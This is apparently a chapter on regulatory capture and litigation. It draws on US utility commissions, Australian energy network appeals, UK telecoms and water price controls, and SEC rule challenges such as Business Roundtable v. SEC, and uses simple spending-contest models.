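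Galanter called his argument speculative, and the early data were inconclusive. A study of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities found that businesses and government bodies won more often as plaintiffs than individuals did, but that may be because they sued over debts that were easy to prove. *Do the 'Haves' Still Come out Ahead?* (Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay, 1999) recounts that the argument was influential enough for the University of Wisconsin to hold a conference on it in 1998. Later studies of electricity regulation are a more relevant test because they compare decisions across states where regulators and customers had different resources.

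### A contest over spending

What a party spends on a case depends on its stake as well as its wealth, because even a rich party won't spend much on a case it cares little about. Suppose a firm and an agency are fighting over a price decision, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. The firm has £900,000 at stake. The agency's officials count only their own budget and reputation, so they act as if they had £100,000 at stake.

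If the firm spends *x* and the agency spends *y*, the firm wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). An extra pound from the firm raises that probability by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². The firm keeps spending until an extra pound adds only a pound to its expected winnings, which happens when 900*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The agency stops when 100*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Solving the two equations shows that the firm spends 81, nine times the agency's 9, and wins 90% of the time.

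If the agency acted on the public's full stake, which is also 900, each side would spend 225 and have an even chance of winning. The table adds two cases in which the agency cares about the full 900 but has a limited budget.

| Stake the agency acts on | Agency's budget | Agency spends | Firm spends | Firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no limit | 9 | 81 | 90% |
| 900 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 90% |
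| 900 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 900 | no limit | 225 | 225 | 50% |

An agency that has plenty of money but little reason to use it does exactly as badly as a committed agency with no money. A larger budget helps the committed agency, but officials at the other, who act on a stake of 100, would spend the extra money on something else.

Officials may not hear about the public's stake because it is spread thinly across many people. Engstrom (2013) describes this thin spread as a source of unequal influence in the classic theory of capture. A public stake of £900,000, for example, is £3 each when shared among 300,000 households.

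The firm may also have more at stake than the sum in dispute, if the ruling will apply to its later cases. But so may the agency, because a defeat could bind it in dealing with every other company it regulates. A far-sighted agency might therefore care more about a precedent than any single firm does, though an agency that worries mainly about this year's budget will not.

Equal spending has a cost of its own. Total legal spending rises from 90 to 450, half the sum at stake, and if the dispute is only about whether customers or shareholders get the money, society as a whole gains nothing directly from the lawyers' extra work. (Legal spending in Australia's energy appeals, discussed in the next section, gives some idea of the real sums.)

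The model's worst fault is that it leaves out merit. Some arguments fail however much is spent on them. If the agency has the better case, each pound it spends might have as much effect on the judge as nine pounds from the firm. With the original stakes of 900 and 100, the firm then spends 225, the agency spends 25, and the firm wins half the time instead of 90%. Merit greatly reduces the firm's advantage, but the firm still does far better than it deserves. Spending also has limits in real courts, because a tenth lawyer adds less than the first and briefs can only be so long. The 90% figure therefore illustrates how unequal stakes work but is a poor forecast of any actual case.

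### What the regulator doesn't know

Lawyers also need facts to argue with, and the firm usually has more facts than the regulator. Fremeth and Holburn (2010), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, explain how this helps companies in American electricity regulation. A state utility commission must base its decisions on documented evidence, or a court may overturn them as arbitrary. To cut a company's rates, the commission has to build the case itself. When the company requests an increase, it supplies the evidence and the commission has to find the flaws. A poorly informed commission will therefore start fewer cuts and block fewer increases. AI developers also have a knowledge advantage, which a later section examines.

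Even a regulator with access to a company's accounts can know far less than the company does. Fremeth and Holburn describe an accounting analyst at Duke Energy who alleged that the company had under-reported its regulated income by $124 million from 1998 to 2000. North Carolina's commission had not noticed the problem for almost three years. The company settled with the commission in 2002.

To test their explanation, Fremeth and Holburn collected the rate changes that commissions in 48 states made for 190 investor-owned utilities between 1980 and 2000. Commissions approved 947 increases and 218 decreases. High inflation, high interest rates and heavy investment in power stations gave utilities good grounds for increases in the 1980s, so the imbalance alone is not evidence of capture. From 1996 to 2000, decreases outnumbered increases every year.

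Better-informed commissions tended to be less favourable to utilities under similar conditions. The average commissioner had been in office for 3.9 years. Where a commission's average was 2.8 years higher, a utility was 2.3 percentage points less likely to get a rate increase in any year and 1.9 points more likely to get a decrease. These differences are sizeable, given that only about 5% of utilities had a decrease in a typical year. Commissions with more staff for their state's population also cut rates more often, although staff numbers made no clear difference to increases.

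In Fremeth and Holburn's data, longer-serving commissioners made decisions that favoured customers more. This runs against the prediction, by Olney and later theorists, that agencies grow closer to industry as they age.

The result also complicates Leaver's account of the same industry by suggesting that experience matters as well as reputation. The two explanations are compatible, since an official who knows the company's costs has less to fear from a public dispute about them.

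Fremeth and Holburn found that commissioners' experience made more difference where business customers were weaker, and where one utility dominated the state, leaving the commission few other companies to compare it with. Both patterns fit the idea that experience makes up for missing information. The first also counts against another explanation, that long-serving commissioners had fallen under the influence of organised customers, because experience should then have led to the most rate cuts where business customers were strongest. But Fremeth and Holburn could not observe what commissioners knew, and they left the courts out of their analysis. Their results support the claim that knowledge strengthens regulators, but don't show how much of that strength comes from being better able to survive an appeal.

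The companies also reacted faster than the commissions. A rise of 2.4 percentage points in interest rates since a utility's last review made an increase 4.8 points more likely, while a fall of the same size made a decrease only 3.7 points more likely. Fremeth and Holburn point out that this need not be capture, because reviews are expensive and a commission on a fixed budget may be unable to open one even when it suspects a utility's costs have fallen.

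### When the record is too big to use

A firm can gain by giving a regulator too much information as well as by withholding it. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wagner defines "information capture" as using excessive information, and the burden of processing it, to gain control over a regulator's decision.

An American agency writing a rule must consider everything participants send it. They may send as much as they like, and they pay none of the agency's costs of reading it. Courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs and the time for oral argument, and trial judges can exclude repetitive evidence. A large budget can therefore buy more influence over the agency's record than over the court hearing, and the judges will later rely on that record.

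Every page also adds to the other participants' costs. A consumer or environmental group has to pay experts to read the material, and it is hard to interest donors in technical details. Some groups give up, perhaps halfway through. The agency then loses the critics who would have checked the industry's claims and picked out the points that mattered. That leaves it with a one-sided record and a credible threat of a lawsuit from the side that wrote most of it. Wagner notes that a participant in such a contest doesn't need to persuade its opponents if it can wear them down.

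One person reading 50 pages a day would need nearly seven working weeks to finish the 1,664 pages of comments on California's draft rules. A state agency can manage that, but a charity with two analysts may not be able to.

Information capture works even on honest officials who try to resist it. It can also happen by accident, when companies put every possible objection on the record in case they later sue. The accidental kind falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent. Wagner traces much of the system to reformers rather than industry. Ralph Nader and others campaigned in the early 1970s for open records and wider participation so that insiders could no longer make deals in private.

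A large record isn't proof of abuse, however, because a firm that overwhelms a regulator with paper can look much the same from outside as one that answers a difficult question thoroughly. Wagner begins with rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, which are complicated subjects, and a page that an agency skips may contain the error that a court would later correct. She accepts that the point at which information becomes excessive is hard to determine and open to dispute.

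### Paying someone to argue the other side

Many American states have tried to correct the imbalance by paying a public office to represent customers. In 2009, the typical consumer advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. It sees everything a utility files, can call its own witnesses and can appeal the commission's decision in the state courts, but it has no vote on the commission.

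*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes a case in Illinois, where Commonwealth Edison asked in 2006 for higher rates that included an 11% return for its shareholders. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission did not adopt the expert's figure, but it allowed only 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% that its own staff had recommended.

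Fremeth and colleagues studied all 1,349 major electricity rate reviews in the United States from 1980 to 2007. They compared states with and without an advocate, and the same states before and after they created one. The return that commissions allowed shareholders averaged 13.5%, and it was about 0.45 percentage points lower where there was an advocate. For the average utility in 2007, that meant $7.9 million less operating income a year, or about $6 off a household's annual bill.

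Utilities were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year if their state had an advocate. Utilities start most reviews, so they probably put off requests when they expect stiffer opposition, an anticipatory effect that works against the firm.

It also makes the effect on returns harder to measure, because the reviews that take place are the ones companies thought they could win. A simple comparison gave a difference of only 0.33 points, and correcting for the missing reviews raises it to 0.45. A third estimate, meant to isolate the advocate's effect, relied on the fact that states with an ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, were more likely to have a consumer advocate too. It put the difference at 0.83 points, but it is less convincing because consumer-minded politics may have produced both offices and also led commissioners to allow lower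 returns even without an advocate.

The spending contest helps explain how such a small office could matter. With stakes of 900 and 100, an advocate that always spent 50 would cut the firm's chance of winning from 90% to 76%, even if the agency then spent nothing. But the contest is based on the assumption that the public wants the firm to lose. Fremeth and colleagues measured whether returns fell, but not whether the lower returns were closer to the right level, and a return that is too low can discourage investment that customers need.

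An advocate may also favour some customers over others. Households in states with an advocate paid less relative to businesses. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that this saved households $42 a year, compared with $6 from lower returns. Businesses paid for the $42 saving. Fremeth and colleagues advise caution because the estimate depends on just three states that created advocates after 1990.

### Do opposing threats cancel out?

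If customers as well as companies can appeal, a regulator may have nothing to gain by giving way to a company. A concession that prevents a lawsuit from the company invites one from the customers, so the safest decision is the one easiest to defend in court. Leaver's model supports this argument, because the regulators in it lean towards generosity only when nobody exposes their generous mistakes.

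The company's and customers' threats to sue have to be about equally strong, though. Suppose any lawsuit costs the regulator 20, as in the earlier worked example. If the company sues over 90% of tough decisions, being tough costs the regulator 18 on average. If customers sue over 10% of lenient decisions, being lenient costs it 2. A regulator that wants to avoid lawsuits will still lean towards the company until customers are just as likely to sue.

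The company does not always have more money or more at stake than its opponents. Large industrial customers, for example, have the funds and the motive to fight a utility. Fremeth and Holburn found that when businesses' share of a utility's electricity sales was eight percentage points above average, the utility was 9.2 points less likely to get a rate increase and 5.9 points more likely to face a decrease. Groups that care about a principle can also fight harder than their finances would suggest, and Galanter expected them to be less willing to settle. Utilities won fewer rate increases in states where more people belonged to the environmental group Sierra Club.

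In the same data, a consumer advocate for households cut the chance of a rate increase by about 10 percentage points but had no statistically clear effect on the chance of a decrease. Fremeth and Holburn's explanation is that a utility has to disclose its accounts when it asks for a rate increase, and its opponents can then search them for mistakes. When it hasn't asked for an increase, outsiders struggle to show that its profits are too high. This fits Galanter's argument fairly well, since organised customers with money could both block increases and win cuts, while those who relied on a small public office could usually only block increases.

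Even a well-run advocate can't follow every case. New Hampshire's office said that it devoted most of its limited resources to cases that involved important policy or precedent, or a particularly heavy burden on customers. This is sensible for a repeat player, but it leaves the smaller decisions to the company and the commission. The right to appeal also helps only when there is a decision to appeal. Customers can challenge a lenient order, but they may never hear of a tougher one that officials abandoned in draft.

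Equal threats of litigation can give the regulator a reason to put off deciding. If both sides would sue 90% of the time, any decision costs it 18. Delay benefits whoever prefers the existing rules. Customers gain when it holds up a price rise, and a firm gains when it holds up a new restriction. A utility whose costs have fallen also gains, because it keeps its old rates until someone else proves they are too high.

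## What happened when energy, telecoms and water companies appealed repeatedly?

From 2008 to 2017, Australian electricity and gas networks could ask a tribunal to review the merits of the price controls their regulator set. They did so most of the time, and the federal government eventually abolished the right. British telecoms companies also appealed often in those years. British water companies can demand a new decision too, but they have to put the whole price control at risk, and most accepted the latest decision.

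### How Australia's appeals worked

The companies that own Australia's power lines and gas pipes are monopolies. Every five years the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) decides how much revenue each electricity network may collect from customers. Network charges make up around 40% to 55% of a household's electricity price, according to *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Abolition of Limited Merits Review) Bill 2017* (Power, 2017), a briefing for members of the Australian Parliament.

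Energy ministers decided in 2006 to let companies and other affected parties appeal decisions by the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) to the Australian Competition Tribunal. They wanted to correct regulatory mistakes, improve decisions and encourage investment. The system, called "limited merits review", began in 2008. An appellant had to show that the AER had made a material error of fact, used its discretion incorrectly or acted unreasonably. The Tribunal worked mainly from the material the AER had when it made its decision, and could uphold the decision, change it or send it back. It also had to refuse cases that raised no serious issue or involved too little money. Ministers expected these limits to keep appeals uncommon.

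A regulator makes many separate judgements when it sets a price control. For an electricity distributor, the AER had to make 26, on matters such as the rate of return and the treatment of different services. A company could contest the judgements it thought too harsh and leave the generous ones alone. Rod Sims, who chaired Australia's competition authority, called this cherry-picking.

Cherry-picking can push prices too high even if the tribunal never makes a mistake. Suppose a regulator makes ten judgements, and each is wrong by A$10 million. Five give the company too much and five give it too little, so the total is right. The company appeals against the five that gave it too little, and the tribunal corrects three of them. The company now collects A$30 million more than it should.

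Customers could restore the balance by appealing against the five errors that favoured the company, if they could find them and afford the lawyers. Otherwise appeals only raise bills, even though the tribunal only corrects mistakes. In Australia, the regulator and the companies argued for several years along roughly these lines, with the regulator making the first point and the companies the second.

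### Who appealed, and what they gained

The AER (2016), in a submission to a review of the system, counted applications against 32 of the 51 decisions made since 2008 (63%), excluding a few cases still in progress. A year later, the federal energy department told a Senate committee that companies had appealed against two thirds of decisions and that networks had started every appeal. The Parliament of Australia's *Issues raised in evidence* sets out the committee's findings.

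Two consumer groups also applied for reviews in 2015, according to *"Inconvenient Guests"?* (Mansour and Greenwood, 2018), so the claim that only networks appealed is slightly too strong. The Tribunal allowed the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), where both authors were solicitors, to proceed. It turned the other group away because the group had not raised its argument clearly enough with the AER beforehand. In both cases the network was contesting the same decision anyway.

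The AER told the committee that all but one of more than thirty appeals had raised network revenues. It put the increases from appeals between 2008 and 2013 at about A$3.5 billion. Networks had since sought about A$7.2 billion more in cases that were still unresolved in 2017. The government said appeals had cost consumers A$6.5 billion since 2008, but Power points out that the government never explained how it calculated this.

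These figures overstate how successful the companies were by the end. In October 2016 the Tribunal rejected every argument from SA Power Networks, the South Australian distributor. A year later it did the same to all five distributors in Victoria, and the AER seems to have made its count before those rulings. But a company that lost still kept the revenue the AER had originally allowed it, so it was worse off only by its legal fees.

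PIAC told the committee that the three electricity distributors in New South Wales had paid about A$90 million in legal costs, around 8% of their net profit for 2014–15. That was about 180 times the roughly A$500,000 that PIAC and Energy Consumers Australia, a national consumer body, spent on the Tribunal case and the court case that followed it. The consumer groups did not face the companies alone, because the AER was also defending its decisions.

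The A$90 million was probably a sensible investment for the companies. When the litigation ended in 2017, the federal energy minister, Josh Frydenberg, said the result would raise prices in New South Wales by about A$3 billion. If he was roughly right, the spending was worthwhile as long as it improved the companies' chance of success by about three percentage points.

### The 2013 reform

Australian retail electricity prices rose by 70% between June 2007 and December 2012, and in most states network costs were the main reason. Appeals accounted for only part of that increase, but ministers were worried enough to bring forward a planned review of the system.

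The three experts who carried it out found that appeals had become common. They thought the Tribunal concentrated on isolated points without asking whether the whole decision was sound, and paid too little attention to consumers' long-term interests. Its hearings were so formal that consumer groups found them hostile. The experts still thought merits review was worth keeping, because the AER had wide discretion and somebody needed to check how the regulator used it.

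Ministers followed their advice and changed the law in 2013. From then on the Tribunal could alter a decision only if the new one would be "materially preferable" for consumers in the long term. It also had to take reasonable steps to consult consumers. Groups that had taken part in the AER's process could apply for a review themselves, and the law protected smaller consumer groups from most of the other side's legal costs.

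The price controls for 2014 to 2019 were the first major test. After comparing networks' costs, the AER concluded that the electricity distributors in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory were less efficient than their peers, and allowed them much less than they had asked for. The companies appealed, and so did PIAC, which argued that the AER had still been too generous.

In February 2016 the Tribunal sided with the companies on operating costs, the cost of debt and tax, and with the AER on the return to shareholders. The new consumer test made little difference. Mansour and Greenwood explain that the Tribunal thought consumers benefit in the long run when regulation is efficient and companies can recover their efficient costs, so correcting a regulatory error would usually count as good for consumers, even if it raised their bills. In the invented example above, each of the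 three corrections would pass this test, although together they leave the total A$30 million too high.

The AER took the Tribunal to the Federal Court, which in May 2017 upheld the Tribunal on operating costs and debt but sided with the AER on tax. The tax dispute concerned the value of the tax credits that shareholders receive. Energy Networks Association (ENA), the companies' trade body, had complained in its *Review of the Limited Merits Review Regime* (2016) that the AER kept contesting the issue after losing several times in the Tribunal.

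Consumer groups never got a price control reduced below the level the AER had set. But Mansour and Greenwood argue that the groups' presence changed how companies weighed an appeal, because a review could now in theory reduce their revenue. They suggest that PIAC's argument for a lower return to shareholders may have helped the Tribunal to keep the AER's figure, and that this may have persuaded SA Power Networks to drop the point from its own appeal. Both suggestions are plausible, though they come from lawyers for PIAC, and nobody can tell what the Tribunal would have done without it.

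The reform did not make appeals any rarer. Networks sought reviews of 12 of the next 19 decisions, which is again 63%.

The AER had given a different impression in May 2015, when it told another government inquiry that fewer businesses were appealing, that they were appealing on narrower grounds, and that it was winning more often. ENA quoted this back to the AER the following year. In 2015 the AER was describing how well it was doing its job, whereas by October 2016 it was arguing for abolition. It may have changed its mind after the wave of appeals over the 2014–19 decisions, but its general statements about trends deserve some caution.

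### Writing for the tribunal

Appeals affected the companies' behaviour long before any hearing. Some told AER staff that they had written their material for the Tribunal, not for the AER. The AER says that companies sent it large amounts of complex material so that they could refer to it on appeal. Some submitted reports that their lawyers had prepared or commissioned. Others ignored the reasoning in the AER's draft decisions and then appealed on the same points.

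The companies also sent important material late, often just before the AER's legal deadline. The rules made this a good tactic. The Tribunal looked mainly at what the AER had received, so a company had to give the AER its evidence at some point. But if the evidence arrived in the last few weeks, neither the AER nor any consumer group had time to answer it, and the company could go to the Tribunal with an expert report that nobody had properly challenged.

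In mid-2014 eight companies sent the AER about 9,000 documents, totalling 110,000 pages, with their initial proposals. By the time the New South Wales and Capital Territory cases reached the Tribunal, it had more than a million pages. The AER could spend up to 32 months on a price control, with a staff of analysts and outside experts, while the Tribunal aimed to finish a review in three months. Wagner's idea of information capture fits these facts well, except that the companies could overwhelm two decision-makers instead of one.

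The AER responded by writing longer and more legalistic decisions that tried to deal with every point a company might raise on appeal, and it asked barristers to check parts of them before publication. Its final decisions for the New South Wales distributors were each more than 1,400 pages long. Bruce Mountain, an energy economist, told the Senate committee that the prospect of an appeal made it harder for the regulator to judge a company's proposal as a whole.

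In all these ways, the expectation of appeals affected how the AER prepared and wrote its decisions. The best evidence suggests that it did not also lead the AER to allow companies more money, at least in the later years. The 2014–19 decisions were severe, and the AER made them knowing that the companies would almost certainly appeal. It resembles the regulator in the earlier worked example that sets the stricter rule and defends it in court.

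Most of this account comes from the AER, which wanted the appeals abolished, but some of it has support from the other side. Paul Italiano, chief executive of the transmission company TransGrid, conceded to the committee that networks could exploit the system for commercial advantage where consumers did not clearly benefit. His concession carries more weight because he opposed abolition.

### The networks' reply

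The companies' simplest answer was that they appealed because the AER made mistakes. Ministers had announced that companies had brought 52 appeals and that the courts had "ruled against consumers" in 31. Frontier Economics (2017), a consulting firm that opposed abolishing these appeals, argued that this meant the AER had been wrong 31 times. It added that an appeal could succeed only if the decision contained an error, so abolition would make a difference only when the AER was wrong.

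Some of the errors seem to have been serious. ENA says that in the New South Wales cases the AER relied too heavily on an untested method of comparing companies' costs and applied it in statistically flawed ways. The Federal Court later left the Tribunal's ruling on operating costs in place.

The claim that abolishing appeals matters only when the AER is wrong is less convincing. Companies can cherry-pick which errors to appeal, and correcting only some of the errors can make the total worse. Julia Mansour of PIAC also told the committee that a price control rests on forecasts and contested economic theories, so several different answers may be defensible. A tribunal that prefers one of them has not necessarily found a mistake in the usual sense. Appeals also changed how companies and the AER behaved when the AER was right.

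ENA's other main argument was that investors who fear arbitrary decisions will charge more for their money. Networks need to raise billions of dollars for equipment that lasts for decades, and ENA estimated that an increase of just 0.05 percentage points in the cost of capital would add about A$250 million to bills over five years. It cited a Royal Bank of Canada survey in which 85% of investors called merits review crucial. About half expected the cost of capital to rise if merits review ended, while 28% expected little or no effect.

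On ENA's figures, an increase of 0.05 points in the cost of capital would cost consumers A$250 million. The increase would have to be 0.7 points to cost them A$3.5 billion, the amount that the AER attributes to appeals between 2008 and 2013. ENA's example of a stronger investor reaction, a one-notch downgrade of the companies' credit ratings, was an increase of 0.2 points, or about A$1 billion. The comparison favours abolition only if most of the A$3.5 billion was money that the companies should not have had. To the extent that the Tribunal was correcting real underpayments, customers were paying what the networks' services cost.

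Setting prices too low can also do harm that takes years to appear. Frontier Economics compared the AER's approach to the underfunding of Britain's railways before the fatal crashes at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 and Hatfield in 2000, which led to a costly programme of catch-up investment. The Electrical Trades Union told the Senate committee that the Tribunal's 2016 ruling had saved an estimated 2,000 maintenance jobs. The AER replied that it sets only the companies' total revenue, and that they decide how to spend it.

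The evidence does not settle how much of the extra revenue was justified. Nobody reworked the price controls independently to find out what the right totals would have been, including the errors that favoured the companies. That makes Australia a clear case of routine challenge, but only a possible case of regulatory capture. It meets the persistence test easily. The capacity test is harder to apply, because every network had money and lawyers, so there was no poor company with the same argument to compare them with. (The consumer groups come closest, and they got nothing beyond what the AER had already decided.)

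### Abolition and what followed

In December 2016 federal and state energy ministers agreed that the system was failing and raising prices, but they could not agree to abolish it. Frydenberg blamed Queensland and New South Wales, which owned network assets, for blocking reform. If he was right, governments with a stake in the companies' revenue could veto changes to the appeal rules. On 20 June 2017 the federal government announced that it would abolish the system on its own, and Parliament passed the law that October.

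Companies could still ask a court for judicial review. In evidence to the Parliament of Australia, Infrastructure Partnerships Australia objected that a court would let a bad decision stand if the AER had followed the right process. The AER considered judicial review a sufficient check and expected companies to use it less routinely because its scope is narrower.

The AER told the committee that some networks had already begun to deal more constructively with their customers and the regulator, and that this had continued after the June announcement. Only one appeal followed the three decisions it had issued earlier in 2017, and that appeal was dropped before a hearing. ENA and Energy Consumers Australia also reported closer cooperation. Several networks had set up customer committees, which gave consumers more chance to press for affordable prices.

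Three decisions are too few to prove much. The companies also had a strong reason to behave well, because governments had been reviewing the appeal system since August 2016 and the companies wanted to keep it. The AER received an extra A$67.4 million when the government announced the abolition of merits review, and the money may have improved its work independently of that change. The committee's evidence ends in October 2017, before the AER had completed a full round of price controls without merits review.

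In 2018, Mansour and Greenwood feared that companies would take their arguments to the Federal Court instead. The New South Wales distributors had already filed for judicial review alongside their Tribunal appeals, often on much the same grounds. Consumer groups would find it harder to go to court, since they might have no right to bring a case and could have to pay the other side's legal costs if they lost. Abolition could then leave companies as the only parties able to challenge the AER, the imbalance the 2013 reform was meant to correct.

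### A "one-way bet" in British telecoms

The British government had similar worries about appeals against Ofcom, the telecoms regulator. Companies could challenge many of Ofcom's decisions on their merits before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. Between 2008 and 2012 Ofcom set nine price controls and faced seven appeals against them. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' consultation *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals* (2013) raised the concern that companies might see such appeals as a "one-way bet".

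As in Australia, a company chose which parts of a decision to contest. It stood to gain a lot and risked little. Only 5 of 30 appeals led to a costs order, so a company that lost could usually expect to pay only its own lawyers.

The government also reported claims that the threat of appeals had made Ofcom reluctant to act. If so, the threat affected the substance of Ofcom's decisions before any appeal was brought, which the Australian evidence does not show. The claims are hard to assess because a regulator's critics may blame appeals for decisions that it avoided for other reasons, and Ofcom itself stood to gain from a system with fewer appeals. Testing the claims would require a count like Leaver's for the American utility commissions.

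Most of the appeals in those years failed, but that is consistent with the idea of a one-way bet. If an appeal costs a company £2 million and could bring in £20 million, it is worth bringing whenever the chance of success is above 10%. A sensible company might therefore keep appealing even if it lost eight or nine such cases out of ten.

The failed appeals are evidence against the stronger claim that companies were rewriting Ofcom's decisions through the courts. If most appeals changed nothing, their influence must have come mainly from delay, the work they caused and the measures Ofcom decided not to attempt. Some successful appeals were useful. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills acknowledged that several recent appeals against regulators had exposed clear factual errors.

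Comparing how often companies appeal against different regulators can also mislead. The department estimated that the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulated airport charges, had the highest proportion of contested decisions of any British regulator it examined. This was because, until the law changed in 2012, the authority had to send every price control to the Competition Commission, a public body that reviewed several regulators' work, before the decision could take effect.

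A regulator should also be less likely to favour one company in telecoms than in energy. The charge for using a telecoms network is income for its owner and a cost for the rivals who depend on it. If Ofcom sets the charge too high, a large rival with good lawyers may appeal, whereas an Australian household could hardly sue over its electricity bill.

### Why water companies have more to lose

The procedure is different for water companies in England and Wales. If a company rejects its price control, the regulator, Ofwat, refers the dispute to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over the Competition Commission's work in 2014. The CMA then makes a new decision in the public interest, under the same statutory duties as Ofwat.

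The CMA has to reconsider the whole matter, so the company cannot limit the case to the points it dislikes. The CMA runs its own investigation and decides what evidence it needs. If Ofwat was too strict about the company's running costs but too generous about its return on investment, the CMA can correct both, and the company may end up with less than Ofwat had offered.

In the invented example with ten judgements, a review of this kind would find errors in both directions. If the CMA found three of the five errors that hurt the company and three of the five that helped it, the total would not change, and the company would have gained nothing from the legal fees it paid.

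The risk is smaller in practice than in theory. According to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, the Competition Commission was likely to concentrate on the points where the company and the regulator disagreed. A company disagrees with the judgements that went against it, so it keeps some of the advantage of cherry-picking.

The most recent example is Ofwat's 2024 price review, which set water bills for the five years from April 2025. Five of the 16 companies asked for a new decision, and in March 2026 the CMA gave them 17% of the extra money they had sought.

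Fewer than a third of the water companies challenged their price controls, compared with nearly two thirds in Australian energy. The risk of ending up worse off may explain some of the difference, but one review of 16 companies is too little evidence to tell how much. The other 11 may have been reasonably content with what Ofwat allowed them. The five that appealed presumably thought the risk worth taking, so a risk of this size does not deter a company that feels badly treated.

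The 17% could mean either that most of the companies' complaints were weak or that the companies had asked for far more than they expected to get. Either way, they received more than Ofwat had given them, so a procedure that puts the whole decision at risk can still correct a regulator.

### What makes appeals routine

The three systems differed in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| | Australian energy, 2008–2017 | UK telecoms, 2008–2012 | UK water, 2024 review |
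|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the issues? | The appellant | The appellant | The CMA, which had to reconsider the whole decision |
| Could a company end up with less? | Only if a consumer group or government won a challenge | Unlikely from its own appeal | Yes |
| Who controlled the evidence? | Companies, by filing late with the regulator | Mainly the parties | The CMA |
| How often did companies challenge price controls? | 63% of decisions, including some on gas access | 7 appeals against 9 price controls | 5 of 16 companies |

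Three systems are too few to separate the effect of each feature statistically, but a calculation can indicate which should matter most. Suppose a review could raise or lower a company's revenue by £20 million, and lawyers cost £2 million. The company thinks it has a 30% chance of an increase if it contests only the points that hurt it. The appeal is then worth an average of £6 million before legal costs and £4 million after, so the company appeals.

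If the company must pay the regulator's legal costs of £1 million whenever it fails, the appeal is still worth £3.3 million, so the company still appeals. But if the review covers the whole decision and has a 25% chance of reducing revenue by £20 million, appealing loses the company £1 million on average. The company then accepts the regulator's decision unless it is more confident of its case.

In this example, the freedom to choose the issues and the lack of risk to existing revenue matter far more than who pays the lawyers. That fits Australia, where the New South Wales distributors were willing to spend A$90 million. Appeals in these systems are "low cost" only relative to the sum at stake. But a bill for the other side's lawyers could ruin a consumer group, so stricter rules on costs may deter customers from going to court more than they deter companies.

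Allowing new evidence on appeal adds to the incentive because it gives a company a second chance to make its case. If a tribunal accepts material that the regulator never saw, a company can save its best arguments for the appeal. Restricting the tribunal to the regulator's record does not remove the problem, because companies can add material to the record at the last minute, as they did in Australia. Under either rule, the regulator and the company's opponents need time to reply.

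Australian networks could also raise the same issue repeatedly. The AER published a guideline on the rate of return in 2013 after long consultation, but it was not binding, so each company could dispute the rate in its own price control and again before the Tribunal. The rate of return came up in most appeals, and an ENA representative told the Senate committee that settling it once for the whole industry could eliminate up to three quarters of them.

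## What did litigation by banks, funds and business groups do to financial rules?

Australian networks appealed against decisions about their own revenue, whereas banks, investment funds and business groups in the United States more often sue over general rules, usually through trade associations. A win can remove the rule for the whole industry. Since 2010, US agencies have lost or given up several important financial rules, in some cases because a court forced them to, in others because they feared a court would, and in others because a new president had appointed people who disliked the rule. Only the first two kinds of case are evidence of the influence of lawsuits.

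### Why cost-benefit analysis became the main ground of attack

Congress leaves much of the detail of financial regulation to agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, brokers and investment advisers. The SEC's five commissioners adopt rules by majority vote after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. A business that objects to a rule usually has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to set it aside.

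For decades presidents have required most agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules and show the results to the White House. A company generally can't sue over a poor analysis, because the requirement comes from a presidential order that courts do not enforce. The SEC, as an independent commission, was long exempt from the order, but Congress had given it a similar duty by statute, which courts can enforce. When the SEC writes a rule, it must consider the effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation (businesses' ability to raise money).

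The statutes don't explain how thorough the SEC's cost-benefit analysis has to be. Kraus and Raso argue in *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the SEC made this worse by failing for years to define the duty, which left courts and commenters to work it out case by case. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the SEC because the agency had not properly considered the costs of new conditions for mutual funds' boards. In 2010 the same court threw out a rule on annuities linked to the stock market because the SEC had claimed that the rule would increase competition without first establishing how much competition there already was under state law.

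Challengers can use this ground against almost any rule, because every new rule depends on forecasts and a good economist can usually find a weak one. They can also win without showing that the SEC lacked the power to act. Kraus and Raso add that strict procedures designed for executive agencies don't fit a commission with several members. For example, after the economists have analysed a draft, a commissioner may demand a change to it in return for the deciding vote.

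The business groups had a simple reply, which was that Congress had imposed the duty and the SEC kept neglecting it.

### Business Roundtable v. SEC

Shareholders elect a company's directors, but the voting papers a company sends out normally list only the board's candidates. In 2010, any shareholder who wanted to nominate someone else had to pay for separate papers and a campaign. That August, the SEC adopted a "proxy access" rule to let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company's voting stock for at least three years include their candidates in the company's papers, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Proxy Access Rule Vacated*. Congress had confirmed a month earlier, in the Dodd-Frank Act, that the SEC could write such a rule.

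The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued in September and asked the SEC to suspend the rule until the court ruled. The SEC agreed in October, so companies did not have to apply the rule to their 2011 annual meetings, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' notes to clients. The lawsuit had delayed the rule by at least a year before any judge considered the arguments.

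On 22 July 2011, three D.C. Circuit judges set the rule aside in *Business Roundtable v. S.E.C*. They found that the SEC had acted arbitrarily because it had again failed to assess a rule's economic effects. The SEC had suggested, without evidence, that boards might often choose not to spend money opposing shareholders' candidates, and it had not estimated the cost if boards did oppose them. It had relied on thin evidence that contested elections improve companies' performance and discounted studies that found the opposite. It had also failed to answer the objection that unions and public pension funds might use the rule to win concessions for workers at other shareholders' expense.

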